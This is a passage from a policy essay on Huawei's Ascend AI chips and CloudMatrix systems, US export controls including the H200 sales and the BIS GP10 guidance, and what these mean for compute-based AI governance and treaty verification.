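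There are reasons to discount the result a little. Huawei tuned its own system but took the Nvidia numbers from elsewhere, so the conditions differed. In decode, for example, the H100 processed larger batches of requests and took slightly longer per token. The test also compared the 910C with chips from 2022 and 2023, not with the Blackwell chips in an NVL72. But the engineers did test their compressed version of R1 on 16 benchmarks, and its scores were close to those of DeepSeek's official service.

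The network also worked as Huawei intended. When Zuo and colleagues spread the experts over 256 dies, sending tokens to them took 152 microseconds, compared with 194 on a cluster of H800s. Collecting the results took 149 microseconds, compared with 360 on the H800s.

Huawei also sells access to models running on CloudMatrix. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (Xiao, He and colleagues, 2025) describes this service, which runs DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and other Chinese models. In a controlled test with prompts and answers of fixed length, it reached a peak of 2,400 tokens per second per chip in decode. For a typical commercial workload, the paper reports only how long users wait, which is 0.9 seconds for the first token and about 35 milliseconds for each one after that.

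The service may not need all 384 chips. In the typical commercial setup, decode ran on 64 chips, fewer than an NVL72 has. Xiao and colleagues reached 2,400 tokens per second per chip on 144 chips, and the same speed when they spread decode across all 384. They arranged the model differently in the two tests, so the results don't rule out a benefit from the extra chips, but the matching speeds are odd if the size of the domain is the system's main advantage.

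Xiao and colleagues also describe failures. Since the experts depend on one another, a fault in one device can stop the whole system. At first the team restarted the entire cluster whenever a chip failed. Later versions of the software can continue with fewer chips, or go back one step and repeat it after a brief network fault.

### Training on Ascend chips

Training is a harder test because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. Huawei has trained its own models on Ascend chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes training a 718-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 of them. The run used 30% of the chips' theoretical computing power, and Huawei reported that the model performed about as well as DeepSeek-R1. Six thousand chips would fill nearly 16 CloudMatrix systems, so a run of this size cannot fit in one scale-up domain, and chips in different systems have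 to communicate over the slower network, as Nvidia's do.

DeepSeek had less success. According to Epoch AI, the company tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a single training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI blames Huawei's software, CANN, which is much less mature than Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA. That is plausible, but this is one customer's experience, and neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has published a technical account of the failure.

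The two cases are compatible because Huawei's engineers could design Pangu Ultra MoE around the chips' weaknesses, whereas DeepSeek was bringing a model and methods it had developed on Nvidia hardware. Outside developers may find Ascends easier to use over time, since the shortage of Nvidia chips gives them a strong reason to help improve CANN. Epoch AI thinks this has started, but that CANN was still years behind CUDA in 2026 and Chinese developers still preferred Nvidia's chips when they could get them. It also found too little evidence from commercial use to conclude that bigger systems make up for the weakness of the chips.

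### The case for selling H200s, and the reply

President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 belongs to Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, and has the same computing power as the H100 but more memory. On 9 December, Bloomberg reported that White House officials had focused on CloudMatrix and found that it performed as well as an NVL72. They had also considered estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. These details come from a letter by the House Select Committee on China (2025), which quotes the report. Bloomberg attributed the account of CloudMatrix to one unnamed person, so it is hard to know how much the system influenced the decision.

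If both beliefs were true, the case for selling was fairly strong. China would soon have millions of competitive chips whatever the United States did, so refusing to sell the H200 would do little to hold back Chinese AI and would mainly send Nvidia's customers to Huawei. Supporters of sales also wanted Chinese developers to keep building on American chips and software. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The US government could also collect a 25% tariff, because the chips were to pass through the United States.

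John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, replied in the letter he sent to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 December. He accepted that a CloudMatrix outperforms an NVL72 but pointed out that it needs more than five times as many chips. He argued that the decisive factor in AI is a country's total computing power, and put the American share of the world's total at about 75%. He doubted that China could make the 910C at scale without foreign parts, "or even at all". He also cited reports that DeepSeek was relying on smuggled Nvidia chips for training, which would be surprising if Huawei's chips were as good.

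Moolenaar was right about the comparison, and the production forecast behind the decision now looks far too high. Three million 910Cs would need 24 million stacks of HBM, nearly twice China's estimated stockpile. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000. Epoch AI later estimated 430,000, and put the computing power of all Huawei's 2026 chips at under 4% of Nvidia's.

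His letter also overstates some things. He called the H200 "generations beyond" what China could make, but on paper it has only about 27% more computing power and 10% more memory than a 910C. The description better fits chips that China can make without TSMC, such as the Ascend 950, which has about half the computing power of an H200. His doubt that China could produce at scale looks less justified now that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million 950s in 2026.

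A country's total compute limits how many people its AI companies can serve and how many experiments they can run, but training a single model takes only part of that total. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000. Leading models now take far more computing power than Llama did, but a country that is well behind in total compute could still train a strong model if it put enough of its chips in one place. CloudMatrix could help with this if the software works.

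### H200 exports in late 2026

In January 2026 the United States began case-by-case reviews of applications to export Nvidia's H200 to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In July, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more Chinese buyers had licences but shipments were still negligible, with both Washington and Beijing scrutinising the trade.

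Sales then rose sharply before stopping. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, with combined computing power equal to more than a third of Huawei's average quarterly output, by Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. The H200 could therefore have added a lot to China's supply if sales had continued at that rate.

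On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned, said the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. According to Technopolis News, new US export rules had come out the day before. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was changing the company's market. Either could be part of the reason, but Nvidia has not confirmed it.

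## The May 2025 US guidance on using Ascend chips, and what the episode meant for compute-based governance

Letting Nvidia sell H200s in China was one way to compete with Huawei. In May 2025, seven months earlier, BIS had tried a harsher approach and warned companies worldwide that they might break US law merely by using an Ascend chip. The warning tested whether the United States could restrict chips it neither made nor sold. That matters for compute-based governance, which aims to steer or monitor AI development by controlling, counting or inspecting the chips it needs.

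### How US law reaches a Chinese chip

The warning rests on General Prohibition 10 (GP10), part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) that BIS enforces. GP10 works a bit like a law against handling stolen goods. If someone knows that an item is tied to an export violation, they may not buy, sell, finance, store, use or service it. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), dated 13 May, applies this to Chinese AI chips in four steps:

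1. The EAR cover the chip, because its designer probably used American software or its manufacturer used equipment based on American technology. This is the foreign direct product rule again.
2. Someone probably needed a US licence, either to send the design files to the factory or to send the finished chips back. The involvement of a company on the Entity List, such as Huawei, could also require one.
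3. Unless BIS granted that licence, designing or making the chip probably broke the rules.
4. Everyone is now on notice. "Knowledge" under the EAR includes being aware of a high probability, so anyone who uses, buys or services the chip may be violating GP10, wherever they are.

BIS named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, a later model in the same family, as examples. The presumption covers any chip from a Chinese company that meets the thresholds of category 3A090, which defines advanced AI chips. Penalties include fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges. A buyer can ask the supplier to confirm that BIS authorised both transfers, but Crowell's law firm alert *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) says the presumption will probably be hard to overcome in practice. The usual licence exceptions don't help either, since GP10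 requires a separate waiver.

BIS made one exception, saying it would not pursue anyone who obtains a chip solely to analyse its capabilities, including through destructive testing. Without this exception, a laboratory that bought a 910C to find out who made it could have broken the same rule as Huawei's customers.

BIS's legal argument is strongest for Ascend chips with TSMC dies, because Huawei has needed a US licence to buy those dies since 2020. The argument is weaker for dies made by SMIC, because BIS has to claim that a Chinese company needed US permission to send its own design files to a Chinese factory.

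### The aircraft list and Lichtenbaum's objection

BIS had used GP10 this way once before. Peter Lichtenbaum (2025) explained in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that the rule used to matter mainly to companies that had reported their own illegal exports and needed permission to keep dealing with the goods. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, BIS published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia in violation of US controls. The list eventually named hundreds of planes, and anyone who serviced one could no longer claim not to know about the apparent violation.

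The chip guidance is weaker than the aircraft listings in two ways. BIS listed particular aircraft because of particular flights, but it presumes that a whole class of chips violates US export controls because of how such chips are usually made. Airliners also have to land at foreign airports, where mechanics and fuel suppliers may fear losing access to American goods, whereas Ascend chips in Chinese data centres never have to leave the country.

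Lichtenbaum, a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, objected to how broadly BIS interpreted the guidance. Officials had told industry groups that a company could violate GP10 by supplying any part for a server that contains an Ascend, or by updating software that supports the chip. He called the legal basis "unclear", because GP10 covers dealings in the tainted item itself, and selling a part for the server is arguably not using or servicing the Ascend. His objection does little to protect companies that run Ascends, since he accepted that BIS had effectively put them on notice.

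### Beijing's reply and Malaysia's retreat

The Commerce Department first announced that using Ascends "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. It soon replaced this with a warning about "the risks of using" Chinese advanced chips, as The Japan Times reported. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) dates the updated press release to 16 May. China's Ministry of Commerce said the substance had not changed, according to CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster. The ministry was right about geography, since the guidance still addresses companies "in the United States and abroad". But the new wording was more accurate, because the guidance creates a presumption of illegality that a user can in principle rebut.

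On 21 May the ministry warned that anyone who helped enforce the guidance could be liable under Chinese law, including the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (Wang, 2025, *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*, China Daily). A bank asked to finance an Ascend data centre could therefore face penalties in the United States if it agreed and in China if it refused because of the guidance. China also accused the United States of undermining the tariff truce they had just reached in Geneva.

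The first public test came in Malaysia on 19 May, when the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, launched an AI project run by a company called Skyvast and said that Malaysia would deploy 3,000 Ascend units by 2026. The next day David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, cited reports of the speech as a reason to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited other countries' access to American chips. Teo's office then retracted the remarks, according to *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips* (Lim, 2025). The trade ministry also said that the government was not involved in the project, The Star reported in *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* (2025).

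Huawei told Lim that it had sold no Ascends in Malaysia, but Developing Telecoms reported that Teo had said eight were already powering the project. Both statements could be true if another company supplied the chips.

The deterrent effect may not have lasted. In September 2026 Malaysia was seriously considering Huawei's chips for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) (Deccan Chronicle, *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, 2026). That would be the first known case of a foreign government formally choosing Chinese AI accelerators over American ones (Сизов, *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*, 2026). Huawei also bid to supply Egypt with 2,008 Ascend chips, and the State Department responded by assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft (Stan, *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data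 centres, US counters*, 2026). The rival bid suggests that American officials did not expect the legal threat alone to deter buyers.

### Enforcement up to late 2026

BIS does not appear to have withdrawn the guidance or punished anyone for using Ascend chips. The law firm Miller Chevalier's review of enforcement up to June 2026, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), mentions the guidance but highlights no case based on it.

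BIS has used each part of its legal theory in a separate case. It cited GP10 against Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software that kept exporting after its lawyers had linked a customer to a Chinese military university. Cadence faced combined penalties of $140 million. In June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million under the foreign direct product rule, over sensors and software that its German subsidiaries had supplied to Huawei. But Cadence's knowledge came from its own staff, and Bosch made the goods. BIS would have a harder case against a company that merely uses an Ascend and knows of a violation only because BIS published a notice.

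BIS promised to update its list of chips as needed, but the published version does not include the Ascend 950. The omission makes little legal difference, because the chip has half the computing power of an H100, which is still well above the 3A090 threshold.

In November 2026 BIS issued a broader rule on advanced chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. Its summary lists no change to the Ascend guidance. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. If licences are slow, the rule could make Huawei's offer to Malaysia more attractive.

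### Four properties of chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the best-known case for compute-based governance in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that computing power is easier to govern than data and algorithms, which, unlike chips, anyone can copy almost for free. Computing power is detectable because large numbers of chips need conspicuous data centres, excludable because a seller can refuse to supply chips, and quantifiable because regulators can count chips and measure their performance. The paper also argued that computing power is easier to govern because very few companies can supply it.

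The episode best supports the claim that supply is concentrated. Huawei's most advanced AI chip contained TSMC dies and Korean memory years after the United States had restricted the company. According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked Washington in 2025 trade talks to relax its controls on HBM, but did not ask for access to TSMC or lithography tools. They took this as a sign that memory was the tightest constraint. The concentration may not last. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, by Patel and colleagues' count. It also designs the memory for its 950 chips itself, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

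Exclusion failed while Sophgo's orders went unnoticed. Patel and colleagues also described suppliers getting HBM into China by attaching it to chips that did not work, and they believed that Huawei was still using shell companies to have network switches made at TSMC. Exclusion also requires a government willing to block sales, and the United States approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a House committee cited in CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). That figure counts approvals rather than deliveries, but it is more than half of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output for all of 2026.

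TSMC knew how many wafers it had sold to Sophgo, and Huawei knows how many Ascends it has built, but outsiders' estimates for 2025 differed by a factor of four. Estimates of smuggled American chips are no more precise. In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to a Senate committee, David Feith (2026) cited an estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

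Large Ascend data centres should be easy to detect because the chips use so much electricity, but finding out where the chips were made is much harder. By the time TechInsights opened an Ascend and found a TSMC die, Huawei may already have had most of the dies that TSMC made for it.

### Chips that American rules cannot modify

Some proposals would build the controls into the chips. In a location check, for example, a chip uses a secret key to answer a message from a server at a known place, and the delay shows the farthest away it could be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less shows that the chip is at most 1,000 km away. The Chip Security Act, one of several bills that Feith urged the Senate to pass, would require makers of advanced chips to add technical measures that detect and prevent diversion.

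These measures would not cover Ascends. Huawei designs the chips and controls their software, so the United States can't make Huawei add a key or have the chips respond to a server. The checks could still reduce smuggling of Nvidia chips, which made up about a third of China's computing power by the middle estimate Feith cited. They would also give Chinese companies that dislike being tracked another reason to buy from Huawei.

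The November 2026 rule is limited in a similar way. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. Operators of data centres already above this threshold must get a licence within 90 days or face future export restrictions. The threat of restrictions is serious for an operator in Singapore that wants more Nvidia chips, but not for one in China that runs on Ascends.

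### What an agreement would need from China

An international agreement to limit AI training would have to cover Ascends, because China could train large models on them. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. Their combined rated computing power is about that of 80,000 H100s. If DeepSeek used 30% of that power, the share Huawei achieved when training Pangu Ultra MoE, the site could perform 10^24 operations in about 12 hours.

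That number is the training limit in a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead the agreement. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, or about 20 910Cs, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor, and the parties would also monitor chip production. These rules would apply to chips from any manufacturer.

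Outside estimates are far too inaccurate for this. Even a 2% error in inspectors' estimate of Huawei's 2026 output would be about 17,600 H100-equivalents, more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. China would have to declare its chip factories, packaging plants and existing stocks, and let inspectors check them.

Inspectors would also need to see factory yields. If SMIC reported that 20% of its Ascend dies worked when the true figure was 30%, it could hide 22,400 good dies a month on 2,800 wafers. After packaging losses, Huawei could turn those into 8,400 undeclared 910Cs a month and, within three months, have as much computing power as Meta used for Llama. Inspectors could also check memory records, because those 910Cs would need about 67,000 stacks of HBM a month. That check would not work for the 950PR if the chip doesn't use HBM, as Epoch AI thinks.

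Once inspectors had found the chips, they would need to know what the chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six ways to check. One relies on security features inside the chips, and two rely on separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. The monitoring devices look most promising for Ascends, since inspectors would not have to trust a chip that Huawei designed. But China would have to let inspectors install them, and most of the technology does not exist yet.

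China's treatment of TechInsights is not encouraging for inspections. When the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) put the firm on its Unreliable Entity List, it accused the listed companies of having "assisted foreign governments in suppressing Chinese enterprises". China punishes investigations that only help the other side, but it might accept inspections under an agreement that also opened American data centres to inspectors.

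### Do controls speed up Chinese substitution?

Without such an agreement, the main policy choice is whether to tighten or loosen export controls. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Gregory Allen (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that Washington should make China's pursuit of self-reliance "as expensive and complicated as possible". Patel and colleagues wrote that controls had been "effective in constraining and limiting Chinese chip production capabilities", and wanted BIS to add the memory maker CXMT to the Entity List. They based their case partly on a forecast that Ascend output would fall in 2026, and that forecast now looks wrong.

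Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls a "failure" in May 2025, according to Lim. He argued that they cost American companies billions of dollars in sales and encouraged China to develop its own chips. A week later he told investors that US policy was based on the assumption that China could not make AI chips, which he called "always questionable" and now "clearly wrong".

Allen replied that China pursues self-reliance whatever the United States does. China came to dominate the solar panel industry without comparable export controls, and its electric-car industry grew with help from Tesla. Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before the United States restricted AI chip sales to China as a whole. Allen conceded that controls had made Chinese leaders and companies more eager to replace American technology. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC, fearing future controls, began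 a campaign involving more than 800 people to remove American technology from its supply chain. But he argued that wanting to replace foreign technology did not mean they could.

This is a good answer about the Chinese government's goals but a weaker one about Chinese customers. Each developer that would rather buy from Nvidia but has to use Ascends gives Huawei revenue and a reason to improve its software. But loosening the controls would not necessarily bring those customers back. Feith noted that China had received no H200s as of April 2026, months after Trump approved the sales, and thought Beijing's resistance might be as much to blame as American licensing.

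The shortage of Ascend chips also limits how quickly Huawei can take markets from Nvidia. Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, according to The Straits Times. The 2,008 chips it offered Egypt are little more than 0.1% of its estimated output for 2026. But higher prices give Huawei more money to invest in production, so Nvidia could lose more foreign sales because of the controls later than it does now.
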